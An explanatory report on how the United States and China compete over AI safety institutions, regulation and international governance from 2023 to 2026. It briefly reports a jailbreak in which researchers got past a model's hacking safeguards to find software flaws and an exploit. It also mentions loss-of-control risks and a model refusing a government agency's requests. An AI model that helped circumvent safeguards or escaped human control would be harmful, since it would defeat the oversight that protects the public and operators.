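# Competition between the United States and China in AI safety and governance leadership

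## What the two countries compete over, and how to judge a safety institution

The United States and China are home to the companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Since 2023 their governments have competed over the control of those systems as well as the systems themselves. Each has set policy for its own developers, backed institutions that test AI or study its risks, and asked other countries to share its view of how the world should manage AI. The risks range from faulty products to AI that helps terrorists make a biological weapon. Some prominent Chinese and Western scientists also fear that AI systems could escape human control.

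Both governments say they take at least some of these risks seriously, and both want to win. In September 2026, a week before a meeting between President Donald Trump and China's leader Xi Jinping, ABC News published an Associated Press report, *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026). It reported that American technology executives were calling cooperation with China necessary to avert the worst outcomes, while each government regarded the other as the problem. The institutions the two countries have built since 2023 developed under these conflicting pressures. An agency that tests a rival's models may protect the public, and it may also give domestic companies a sales argument.

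### Three kinds of leadership

Leading in AI can mean that a country has the best models, has domestic rules that others copy, or sets the agenda of international bodies. Officials switch between these meanings, sometimes within a paragraph.

American companies produce most of the frontier models, meaning those at or near the highest general capability available at the time, and their lead rests heavily on computing power. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* compares Alibaba's plan to invest over $53 billion in AI across three years with the roughly $80 billion that Microsoft spent in 2025 alone. The size of the American lead is disputed. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports that Trump put it at "at least a year" in September 2026, whereas ChinaFile's *Are There Any Good Ideas for AI Governance?*, drawing on Stanford's 2026 AI Index, calls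 it narrow. The ChinaFile piece also describes Chinese firms as arguably ahead in putting AI to work in industry and in winning users across the Global South.

China, however, is ahead on rules. A contributor to the ChinaFile discussion contrasted the Chinese government's dozens of regulatory documents on generative AI, some binding and some not, with an American approach that relies on older law and mostly voluntary measures. Another described draft laws by Chinese legal scholars that cover AI agents (systems that act on a user's behalf), which Western statutes barely address. But the drafts are not law, and issuing many rules does not by itself give China influence abroad. The contributor who praised China's regulatory effort recommended that other governments study which of its measures work, but that does not show that any government has adopted them.

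The Trump administration's *America's AI Action Plan* (White House, July 2025) says, "Whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set global AI standards." On this view, a country can lead without passing a law, because other countries adopt its standards along with its chips and software. Vivek Chilukuri, one of the experts who annotated the plan in CNAS's *Noteworthy* (2025), warned that foreign governments already worry about depending on American cloud providers, and that the administration's announced quest for "dominance" gives them more reason to.

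Leadership of the international agenda is the most open of the three contests. Xi announced a Global AI Governance Initiative on 18 October 2023. That day, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson’s Remarks on the Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023) presented AI's risks as a matter for a global response. In July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to found the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), an intergovernmental body based there, according to News' *China says nations free to choose AI models* (2026). The American plan's section "Counter Chinese Influence in International Governance Bodies" instructs the State and Commerce Departments to press for approaches that favour innovation and American values. By August 2026, American officials were reportedly preparing a letter warning countries that had signed a US statement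 on AI opportunity against rival initiatives.

Third countries can also hold this kind of leadership. Britain convened the first AI safety summit, at Bletchley Park in November 2023, and the United States and China both attended. A country can therefore have the strongest models but few rules for others to adopt, as the United States does, or have weaker models and still found an organisation that 29 governments agree to join.

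### Safety, security and governance in two capitals

In English-language research, "AI safety" usually refers to extreme risks from advanced systems. The AI safety institutes that several governments founded from 2023 took their name from this term, and they try to understand and reduce risks from AI, often by testing models. The US government now uses the word "safety" less, and in 2025 the Commerce Department renamed its AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The government still addresses the hazards, but the Action Plan lists AI help with cyberattacks and with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons among "national security risks". CAISI is responsible for testing whether models can provide such help.

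The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security. *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing* (Sheehan, 2024), written for the Carnegie Endowment, explains that the word can leave unclear whether someone means catastrophic risk, protecting a model against hackers, or controlling politically sensitive content. When the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the main regulator of online services, first required *anquan* evaluations of recommendation algorithms and deepfakes, it wanted to stop forbidden content and violations of citizens' economic and social rights. A company could pass such an evaluation without anyone checking whether its product might help someone build a weapon.

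In its opening passages, the Chinese text of the 2023 Initiative, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *全球人工智能治理倡议* (2023), uses *anquan* for security among nations, for the counterpart of development, for a quality that AI technology should have, and for the safety of society. The ministry's translators wrote "security" or "secure" each time, so the English text has the phrase "ensuring social security", where the Chinese means the safety of society rather than welfare. When Xi met Trump in Shenzhen in November 2026, his remark about guarding against AI's risks was translated in two ways, both fair. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) has "safety risks", while the Xinhua wording quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) has "security risks".

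Context often shows what *anquan* means. In July 2024 the Communist Party's leaders called for a system to oversee AI *anquan*, in a document that sets economic and social policy for years ahead. Sheehan noticed that the clause appears near those on food and drug safety and biosafety, while the rules on AI-generated content appear elsewhere. He concluded that the leaders had large-scale threats to the public in mind, though which ones remained unclear.

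Chinese officials also pair *anquan* with development. The English text of the *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, asks countries to "put equal emphasis on development and security". Sheehan often heard Chinese policy advisers repeat a stronger Communist Party saying, "Failing to develop is the greatest threat to security." Anyone who accepts that will see falling behind the United States as an *anquan* problem in its own right. This view helps explain how a Chinese official can endorse human control of AI and refuse to slow its development without seeing a contradiction.

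The word "governance" also causes misunderstanding, because the two governments use it differently. In the Chinese Initiative it includes testing by level of risk and human control over AI, but also the equal right of all countries to develop the technology, more say for developing countries, and opposition to "exclusive groups" and "unilateral coercive measures". The last phrase is almost certainly a complaint about American export controls, which require a government licence to sell listed goods such as advanced AI chips abroad. American officials under Trump tend to take governance to mean regulation. Interfax-Ukraine's *Трамп на саміті АТЕС виступив проти глобального регулювання ШІ* reported that at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen in November 2026, Trump conceded that AI had some bad elements to manage with care, then ruled out any global regulation of it. The headline of Euronews'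 *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) put the two leaders' positions side by side, although they were partly talking about different things.

Since 2026 the Trump administration has preferred the term "super intelligence", or SI, to "artificial intelligence", because Trump thinks "artificial" suggests something fake. In American government statements, SI usually means AI, not the hypothetical system far beyond human ability that researchers call "superintelligence".

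### Chronology, 2023 to 2026

- 18 October 2023: Xi Jinping announces the Global AI Governance Initiative.
- 1–2 November 2023: At Bletchley Park, China, the United States and 27 other parties sign a declaration on risks from frontier AI.
- May 2024: American and Chinese officials hold a round of talks on AI in Geneva, without meaningful progress.
- November 2024: In Lima, President Joe Biden and Xi affirm the need for human control over nuclear weapons.
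- February 2025: Chinese institutions launch the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), a network that acts as China's counterpart to the safety institutes.
- July 2025: The White House publishes its AI Action Plan, and the Chinese government follows within days with a Global AI Governance Action Plan.
- April 2026: The American developer Anthropic announces Mythos, a model that it withholds from general release because of its hacking ability.
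- May 2026: Trump and Xi meet in Beijing, and their governments agree to open talks on AI.
- July 2026: Twenty-nine countries sign the agreement to establish WAICO.
- September 2026: Trump and Xi meet in Washington and agree to set up a channel for AI incidents.
- 19 November 2026: Trump and Xi meet in Shenzhen and, by the American account, agree that humans should take part in any military decision by AI.

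Official contact on AI resumed only after the Mythos announcement, and ChinaFile's editors suspected that the model had frightened American officials into it. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* counted the Shenzhen meeting as the third between the two leaders in 2026, with another due in December.

### Whether it is a race

The full title of the American plan begins "Winning the Race". Its opening sentence places the United States in "a race to achieve global dominance", which it then compares to the space race. Trump has said repeatedly that the nation that leads in AI "wins". In the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *AI's Great Power Paradox*, Yale researcher Emmie Hine counts only three substantive references to China in the plan, but the plan is based on the premise of a contest with China as the main competitor.

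The idea is older than the Trump administration. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces it to beliefs that spread among American policymakers after the release of ChatGPT in late 2022. The beliefs were that artificial general intelligence (AGI), a hypothetical AI that could outthink the smartest humans, was imminent, that it would arrive suddenly, and that whoever built it first would gain a "decisive strategic advantage", a dominance that the loser could never reverse. If a lead of a few months can settle the balance of power for good, any delay for the sake of caution risks national survival, and keeping advanced chips out of Chinese hands becomes urgent. If building AGI first would not bring lasting dominance, a lead of a few months is only a temporary advantage.

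In *The Myth of the AI Race* (Foreign Affairs, January 2026), Colin Kahl, a former senior Pentagon official now at Stanford, disputed the plan's premise that the race has one finish line and one victor. He argued that the two countries compete in the most advanced models, in chips and data centres, in whose technology and standards the rest of the world adopts, and in building AI into robots, factories and weapons. A lead in one does not automatically carry over to the others. By his figures, American firms control about 70 percent of the world's AI computing power and Chinese firms about 10 percent, yet Chinese companies could still spread cheaper, slightly weaker models more widely and put AI into more machines. He expected an "asymmetric" bipolarity, in which each country leads in different fields, and he thought Trump's December 2025 decision to let approved Chinese customers buy Nvidia's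 H200 chip made that outcome more likely.

Kahl accepts that the two countries are rivals. A few months earlier, he and Mitre counted at least five races with China in *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, including one to bring AI into national security organisations and another to shape the world's AI technology. Other critics go further. *The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026) argues that the contest is not a race and is not worth running, and discusses the racing language alongside Trump's repeal of basic safety reporting requirements for AI companies. Dan Wang, a writer on China whom the Lowy Institute quotes, sees no clear end point and prefers to speak of winning "the AI future", which depends as much on electricity and manufacturing as on models.

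There is also evidence on the other side. One ChinaFile contributor argued that Chinese developers take their idea of the frontier from Silicon Valley, and that all the Chinese labs began to pursue coding once Anthropic had named it as the route to AI that improves itself. That looks like a single race, with Chinese developers behind. In a working paper for the Hoover Institution, the historian Niall Ferguson (2026) described two "barely controlled" races, one among a handful of companies and the other between the superpowers, restrained only by money and physics. The racing view is not confined to Trump's party. In *The Tech High Ground*, Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan (2026), called technology the central front in the competition between the two countries and also invoked the space race.

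The word "race" fits the training of frontier models fairly well, and perhaps military AI, but not the contest over rules and institutions. A government can't permanently set the world's standards by publishing first, and a country that joins one AI organisation can in principle join another. The reported American letter of August 2026 matters because it would turn membership into a choice between camps.

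The Chinese government rejects the word "race", at least in public. Xinhua's *AI not owned by major countries* (2026) reports that the foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning, asked about the global AI race in June 2026, said contest and rivalry should not dominate AI. Her colleague Lin Jian answered reports of the American letter in August with an appeal to drop the "zero-sum mentality", according to Xinhua's *China opposes camp-based confrontation on AI* (2026). Xie Feng, the ambassador in Washington, accepted the metaphor but softened it. *China warns US against creating ‘iron curtain’ around AI* (2026) quotes him as wanting "a race of catching up with one another, not a wrestle" and joint "guardrails and brakes". Trump had already told reporters, as Xi's visit ended, that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes".

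Hine reads China's statements as a mix of real belief and diplomatic strategy, and points out that a 2017 Chinese plan already made AI a pillar of national strength. China is behind in models and short of chips, and it also has the most to gain from openness. Kendra Schaefer, who follows Chinese technology policy for the consultancy Trivium, argues in Trivium China Podcast's *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It* that Beijing takes the risks seriously and rejects only the premise that China's own progress is the danger. The Straits Times' October 2026 commentary *China is ready to address AI risks, just not on US terms* adds that Beijing wants an equal role when countries set the standards.

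### Four questions to ask of each institution

Institutions can't be sorted neatly into honest safety bodies and tools of competition, because the same work can serve both ends. A government has a strong motive to look for real flaws in a rival's product, and a hidden backdoor in a Chinese model endangers its users whatever an American agency's reason for looking. Testing domestic models can also serve both ends. The Action Plan reasons that the dangers found in American frontier models indicate what adversaries will soon have, so testing whether a model can help someone make biological weapons informs both public safety and military planning.

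States have also cooperated on safety because they were rivals. In 2024, Sheehan recalled that the United States shared technology for preventing accidental nuclear detonations with the Soviet Union, since an accident on either side threatened both. He added that AI then had no equivalent technology to share. In a September 2026 essay, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, argued both for keeping advanced chips from China and for cooperating with China on the pace of AI development. The Chinese foreign ministry dismissed the essay as "fearmongering".

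An institution becomes an instrument of rivalry when the aim of gaining an advantage over the other country shapes its agenda, methods or findings. Its results may still be true, but bias usually appears in what it tests, what it leaves out and how officials present the results. Four questions help to identify this bias.

1. Who sets the agenda, and does the mandate name the rival? The White House told CAISI to examine Chinese frontier models for Communist Party talking points and censorship, which names the rival outright. A mandate that names nobody proves less than it seems to: the Chinese Initiative never mentions the United States, and its authors still found room for a protest against technological monopolies.

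2. Do domestic and foreign products face the same tests, and does the institution publish the results? A failure rate for a Chinese model tells a reader little until the rate for an American model on the same questions stands next to it. In the Action Plan, American developers appear as partners in testing for national security risks, while the instruction to look for backdoors and "malign foreign influence" concerns adversaries' systems. Separate tests can each be sound and still give no basis for a comparison.

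3. What do officials use the findings for? They can ask a developer to repair a flaw or warn the people who rely on the model. They can also cite the same finding to keep a competitor out of a market. The White House wanted CAISI's assessments to cover the adoption of foreign systems and "the state of international AI competition", which is information for a trade strategy as much as for a safety one.

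4. Do outside checks confirm the findings? Here open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, have an advantage, because a university in a third country can repeat a government's test without asking permission. With a closed model the developer decides who gets access and on what terms. A mandate that names the rival need not spoil the work, but a result that nobody outside can reproduce leaves readers to rely on the word of an interested party.

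## How each government controls its own AI developers

A Chinese company may not offer a frontier model to the public in China until it has registered the model with the government and tested it in the ways officials prescribe. A US company needs no federal permission to release one, but in June 2026 a letter from the US Commerce Department led Anthropic to switch off its two newest models for all customers.

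### A new model in China

China has no single AI law. Since 2021 its regulators have issued more than half a dozen binding national regulations, each aimed at a particular problem: recommendation algorithms, then deepfakes, then generative AI in 2023, after ChatGPT appeared. The official catchphrase for this method is "small, fast, flexible" (Sheehan 2026, *Trump's AI Order Won't Stymie U.S. Competition with China*). Officials issue a narrow rule quickly, reuse its tools in the next rule, and leave much of the detail to technical standards, which companies and researchers help to write.

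Of China's AI rules, the 2023 regulation on generative AI matters most to Chinese developers. Before releasing a model, a company must register it and test it with thousands of questions on sensitive subjects, from "incitement to subvert state power" to age discrimination. The model has to give "correct" answers to at least 90 percent of them, and the training data goes through a similar screening. Officials review the results, and the company cannot release the model until they are satisfied. Sheehan reports that when the regulation was new, some companies waited several months for an answer, while others read the requirements and moved into industrial applications instead.

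Requiring nine right answers in ten is workable for censorship, because a company can filter or delete much of what slips through, but it would be a poor standard for instructions on making a pathogen, where one complete answer could be enough for someone to make it. The regulation also covers only services offered to the public in mainland China, so a Chinese laboratory can develop its strongest model and use it in-house for months before having to register it.

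Once an AI model is in service in China, its output must carry a notice for users and a second label in the file's metadata that software can read. Online platforms must check for the metadata label. A 2025 national standard now covers labelling, which Caixin Global lists with algorithm filings, safety assessments and ethics reviews as the main tools of the Chinese system. It describes these tools as effective against malicious use and technical failure, but less developed for wider problems such as lost jobs.

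Stricter rules apply if the company turns its model into a companion chatbot, a program that plays a friend or partner. The CAC's December 2025 draft required providers to remind users to take a break after two hours of continuous use, and to have a person take over when a user talked about suicide. Rules for agents are newer. *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (Sheehan, 2026) described them in July as "emerging safeguards".

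When a service breaks the rules, the 2023 regulation lets Chinese officials require the provider to explain its training data and algorithms, order corrections and suspend the service. They can also intervene without relying on a rule. In a commentary that the Slovenian newspaper Delo published after the September 2026 summit, the researchers Lizzi C. Lee and Simon Hedlin report that the government has sent officials into laboratories to discuss limits on releasing the most advanced models.

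Those officials came from two agencies, the CAC and the National Development and Reform Commission, the state's economic planner. The industry ministry, the science ministry and others also oversee AI, and no central body specialises in its safety. Lee and Hedlin write in Delo that some of these agencies lack technical capacity. Many of the people who best understand frontier models work in research institutes that have no authority to demand access to a company's strongest model, read its internal logs or compel a change. So the Chinese state can enter a laboratory whenever it likes, but the officials it sends may not recognise a dangerous capability.

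The history of the rules explains part of this gap. Regulators first used the tests for censorship, and extended their tools to labelling, psychological harm and job losses only in the past two years or so. They addressed catastrophic risk later still, mostly through guidance. China's AI Safety Governance Framework, which a government standards committee revised in September 2025, lists loss of human control and misuse for biological or nuclear weapons among the dangers of AI, but it is not binding. More recently, the CAC has called for monitoring of models' behaviour, safety testing and safeguards against loss of control. The company Z.ai and the Beijing consultancy Concordia AI are drafting a scheme that would sort models into green, yellow and red zones and hold back red models until a review is complete. None of these measures imposes a requirement like the filing system's, under which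 a model must pass a test before the public can use it.

Sheehan adds that technical research on frontier safety is newer in China than in the United States, so a regulator who wanted a binding test for a risk such as a model's ability to evade human control would have fewer Chinese experts to ask. He also thinks the regulators have learned a great deal since 2022, when they first met companies to discuss algorithms and their understanding was crude. Years of drafting test procedures and reading results have made enforcement more streamlined and reasonable. If the government later decides to test for bioweapons risk, it can use the same registration system and working relationships.

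### A new model in the United States

No federal statute or regulation requires a San Francisco AI company to tell the government about a dangerous capability or a safety incident, as Lee and Hedlin point out in Delo. Bills that would change this have stalled in Congress. Federal testers at CAISI examine models before release, but only under voluntary agreements.

In the United States, the binding rules come from the states. California and New York have both passed laws requiring frontier developers to maintain safety frameworks, which are documents explaining how they will find and limit serious risks. California's SB 53, as enacted in September 2025, makes the largest developers publish their frameworks and report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency services office within 15 days. The state attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a violation, which includes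 breaking the company's own published framework. A cautious framework therefore exposes a company to more legal risk than a vague one, which gives companies a reason to be vague. New York's RAISE Act, signed that December, gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. Neither law requires developers to get official approval before releasing a model.

The Trump administration has tried to remove state rules like these. On 11 December 2025 the president signed an order that set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold funding from states that apply them (Barry, 2026, *Trump’s AI executive order is about ‘wokeness,’ not national security*). The order did not create a national framework to replace the state laws (Reason, 2025, *Donald Trump Tries To Override State AI Regulations via Executive Order*). The Justice Department has since joined a lawsuit by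 Elon Musk's company xAI against a Colorado law on algorithmic discrimination, according to the law firm Pillsbury. An executive order cannot repeal a state law by itself, and Bateman and Leicht (2025), in *The Most Likely Outcomes of Trump’s Order Targeting State AI Laws*, expected this one to draw more attention to Congress. The White House has proposed that Congress override state AI laws without creating any new regulator (AGORA, *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026*), but the proposal had not become law by July 2026.

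Another order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, added a voluntary channel for federal testing before release. Trump signed it on 2 June 2026 in response to the hacking abilities of models such as Anthropic's Mythos. Officials first develop a classified benchmark of a model's cyber abilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the government's electronic intelligence service, then uses the benchmark to decide whether the model is a "covered frontier model". The developer of a covered model can then give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing it with "other trusted partners", whom the developer and the government choose together. By the order's text, the 30 days end when the first of these partners get the model, which is earlier than the public release date Sheehan gives as the endpoint.

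The company can decline to take part in any stage. Some officials had earlier spoken of an "FDA for AI", after the agency that approves American medicines, but Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* notes that the order expressly forbids a licensing or preclearance requirement. The law firm Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) nonetheless describes the classified benchmarks and the review window as significant institutional machinery. The benchmarks measure only hacking ability, so on the order's wording, a model that was mediocre at hacking but excellent at designing pathogens would not reach the NSA's threshold.

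Officials filled in the details in a framework that they showed to leading companies at the White House in early August and decided not to publish. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026) describes parts of it, based on accounts from people familiar with the process. The framework reportedly covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities that pose national security risks, though one of those people said that officials had not clearly defined either "state-of-the-art" or "national-security risk". During the review, the model sits in a high-security environment that logs access in detail, and the company's own employees reportedly face limits on using it. If so, the framework touches on the danger of a company relying on a powerful model internally before anyone outside has examined it. Most earlier proposals missed that danger, and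 China's filing rule doesn't cover it.

The framework appears not to cover open-weight models. That spares American developers of open models some work, but it may push their customers towards closed rivals that can call themselves government-approved. It also leaves out the Chinese open-weight models that worry US officials most, although Chinese laboratories seem unlikely to give the NSA their unreleased models in any case.

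Groups with very different politics have objected to the secrecy. On 9 September, 28 groups, including the progressive Public Citizen and the free-market Americans for Prosperity, signed ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), which accepts that some parts may have to stay confidential but asks for the standards, requirements and structure to be published. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, another signatory, had earlier told Nolan that the administration was creating a "de facto licensing regime" behind closed doors. Representative Lori Trahan, who wants a civilian agency to do the work, objected to hiding it inside the national security apparatus. The critics are right that outsiders can't tell whether an unpublished threshold is strict, lax or convenient for the companies involved. Keeping a cyber benchmark classified is easier to defend, since publishing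 it might show attackers what to aim for.

The San Francisco company may also have signed a promise to police itself. On 29 September six executives put their names to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page agreement. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* lists them: the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia, and the president of OpenAI. The leaders of Microsoft and the chipmaker AMD attended and did not sign, and neither did Jeff Bezos of Amazon. The accord asks for four layers of control:

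- internal monitoring of what models can do and whether they behave as intended, with attention to cyber, biological and chemical risks and to models that break into other systems;
- an internal team with the power to check that the monitoring works and that the company fixes problems;
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator;
- a committee of independent board members who receive the reports.

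This is a sensible list, and it goes beyond the June order by covering biology and whether a model behaves as its makers intend. But Trump called the accord "morally binding" because no law binds the signatories to it. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarizes the terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and "police yourselves". Companies have promised to fix serious flaws they find, but not to tell a regulator or meet a deadline. The planned US–China incident channel can carry only what companies report. Lee and Hedlin, in Delo, propose that an industry association or a government agency choose and pay the auditors, so that an auditor's income does not depend on the company it examines.

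### What the US government did to Anthropic

Judged by its published rules, the American state barely reaches into AI companies. Its treatment of Anthropic in 2026 gives a different impression.

The first dispute was about what the military may do with a model it has bought. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, published on 26 February, Amodei (2026) said Anthropic had been the first frontier company to put its models on the government's classified networks, but he refused to drop the limits on two uses, mass domestic surveillance and weapons that kill without a human in ultimate control. DW reported that military officials had threatened to use Cold War-era legislation to force the company to comply. Instead, the Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply chain risk. On 3 March the Secretary of War formally barred its products from the department's contracts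 under two separate laws.

Anthropic sued over both, and the courts have disagreed. In August a federal judge in California ruled that the department had used one law unlawfully, because that law required a bad motive and Anthropic had none. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the ban under the other, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) sets out the evidence that persuaded the majority. Claude, Anthropic's model, had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and the company had told the department that a potential operation would break its terms of use. The department feared that soldiers could die if a model refused to cooperate mid-operation. According to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can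 Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), the judges had no reason to doubt the company's "noble intentions" but held that the legal test depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

The ban covers defence work, including work by contractors, but not work for the rest of the federal government. It may not last, because Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026) reports that the administration opposed the request on 18 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely because the full court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. The reasoning of the September ruling applies well beyond Anthropic. Every frontier model refuses some requests, and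 developers train it to do so mostly for safety. If a refusal is enough to make a supplier a risk, a developer that wants defence contracts has a reason to train its models to refuse less.

In the second dispute, the government wanted tighter safeguards. On 9 June, Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Fable 5, for the general public, had heavy safeguards against misuse for hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer and went to a small group of partners for defensive security work. On 12 June, the government used export control law to order the company to cut off access for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) called the order unprecedented. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

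A report by Amazon researchers prompted the directive. They had found a way around Fable's safeguards (a "jailbreak") and got the model to identify software flaws and, in one case, to show how an attacker could exploit one. Anthropic protested the directive the same day. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company complained that the government's letter gave no details of the security concern, and argued that applying the same standard to everyone would halt nearly all new frontier releases. Anthropic wanted the government to be able to block unsafe releases, but through a statutory process with clear rules.

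Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes how the affair ended. The company tested other models on the reported flaws and found that several weaker ones could also identify them, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Every model it tested could write the one exploit. Anthropic also trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in more than 99 percent of cases but caused more refusals of harmless coding requests. On 26 June the government let selected American organisations use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls entirely.

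Anthropic had an interest in playing the jailbreak down, and nobody has published the Amazon report. But outsiders can check the comparison with other models. If it is right, the US government spent 18 days keeping foreigners from using an ability that a Chinese model already offered, and the order would have been a poor way to improve safety or stay ahead of China. The government knew less than Anthropic about what other models could do, which is a reason to give it good testers before it uses such powers, not only afterwards.

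The US government lifted its restrictions on Anthropic's models in exchange for a set of promises, which *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) takes from a letter by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Anthropic would look for and address security risks, cooperate with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick reserved the right to bring the restrictions back if the company fell short. A frontier safety law might contain similar duties, but these bind only one company, through a letter, at the discretion of one cabinet member.

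In a similar move that month, the White House asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to government-approved partners, and the company complied. OpenAI said it hoped such a process would not become the "long-term default" (Gold, 2026, *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*). Its chief executive, Sam Altman, objected less to the testing than to "the government picking the customers" (Hindustan Times, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models, restoration begins tomorrow*). Some European lawmakers concluded that Washington held a "kill switch" over AI that their countries relied on.

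The Chinese government can close an AI service, shape its answers and inspect a laboratory on site, and it has published many of its rules for doing so. The US government has published far fewer rules for AI developers, but it can use procurement and export law, written for other purposes, to bar a company from defence work and take a product off the world market. In 2026, a Chinese developer could probably predict the conditions for releasing a chatbot better than an American developer could predict those for releasing a frontier model.

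### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October, five days after the accord, Trump announced a task force that might eventually make American policy more consistent. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads the Super Intelligence Force, which coordinates the federal government's dealings with AI companies. Eastern Eye's *Trump’s AI power move* names three other members: the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's research chief and the government's personnel chief. The force answers to Trump and the White House chief of staff. It has 120 days, until early February 2027, to report on AI's risks and opportunities and on what role the government should play. According to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026), it will also reach out to consumers, public interest groups and religious organisations.

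The force can't fine a company or block a model, although Lee and Hedlin write in Delo that it is working on ways for companies to report breaches, hacks and other incidents to the government. Its mandate, in Trump's words, is to ensure that America "continues to lead the World in Super Intelligence". Clayton told the *Wall Street Journal* that "the risk of not being first is high" and that being first would make the risks easier to address, according to Khaleej Times' *Trump names national intelligence chief* (2026). The force might still recommend mandatory incident reports, but someone who believes that coming second is the greatest danger will find it hard to recommend any safeguard that slows development.

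### Whether regulation would hand the race to China

Clayton's reasoning is a mild form of an argument that opponents of AI rules in Washington make constantly. In May 2026 Trump cancelled the signing of a stricter version of the June order hours before the ceremony. That version had 90 days of government testing, while the June order has 30. He told reporters that America was leading China and that he did not want to "get in the way of that lead". An opinion piece on Fox News had warned in December 2025 that "America cannot afford to regulate itself into second place".

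Trump returned to the theme in his summit speech in Shenzhen on 19 November, but reports of his exact words differ. Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* has him opposing "any form of robust regulation". Hürriyet Daily News' *‘US opposes globalist regulation of AI’* has "globalist" instead of "robust", and adds that he has repeatedly warned that international governance could hold America back against China. The first wording would rule out strict American laws and the second only a worldwide regime, though his handling of the May order suggests that he dislikes both.

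Set out in full, the argument needs four premises:

1. The United States and China are in a race that one of them will win.
2. Safety rules slow developers down by enough to change the result.
3. China does not burden its own developers with comparable rules.
4. A Chinese lead would do more harm than the rules would prevent.

If all four hold, American regulation is self-defeating, especially for people who worry about safety. Arbel and Tokson reject the idea of a race altogether. How harmful a Chinese lead would be is largely a judgement about the Chinese government. In *Yes, deep concern about China should influence AI policy in Washington*, Pethokoukis (2026) asks readers to imagine that a Chinese company had unveiled a powerful AI in late 2022. The thought experiment gives a reason to care who leads, but it does not show whether a given safety rule would change who does.

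The claim that Chinese developers face no comparable rules is false. Sheehan replies that China has had the world's most extensive and burdensome AI regulations for the past four years, and that its companies largely caught up with American ones in that time. When the generative AI rule took effect in mid-2023, China's best models were far behind and the gap seemed likely to widen. By early 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek had a model good enough to cause American technology shares to lose hundreds of billions of dollars in value. Neither version of Trump's order required anything close to the vetting of data and models that China required of DeepSeek.

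His evidence also weakens the claim that rules slow developers enough to matter, though less decisively. Sheehan thinks Chinese firms caught up because of researchers, capital and the engineering strength of companies such as Alibaba, and that policy counts for little beside these. He thinks American companies have since regained some of their advantage because they have far more money and computing power. On his account, a 30-day review would matter little because those resources decide the contest. Trump disagreed about the May order, which he shelved. The Hoover Institution quotes him as saying that it "could've been a blocker" to American development. Ninety days is a long time when companies release new models every few months, so someone could consistently support the June order and oppose the May draft.

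A defender of the race argument could reply to Sheehan that China regulates AI heavily but doesn't address the relevant risks. Chinese developers must stop their chatbots from discussing forbidden politics, but no Chinese rule requires them to prove before release that a model can't help build a weapon or escape human control. No US federal rule requires this either. Since neither government has adopted such rules, China's experience since 2023 offers little evidence of how much they would burden developers.

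Rules on political content are easier for developers to satisfy than rules on dangerous capabilities. A company filters political content mostly at the end of development, by screening its data, training the model to avoid certain subjects and testing it on a question bank. A serious test for dangerous biology or autonomous hacking needs scarce specialists, secure facilities and a good deal of computing time, and it gets harder as models become more capable. A developer can patch a failed answer about politics in days, but nobody may know how to remove a dangerous skill without damaging useful ones. Binding frontier rules would also sometimes prohibit a company from releasing a model or using it internally. The Chinese filing system seldom has to do this, because a developer can nearly always make a chatbot acceptable eventually.

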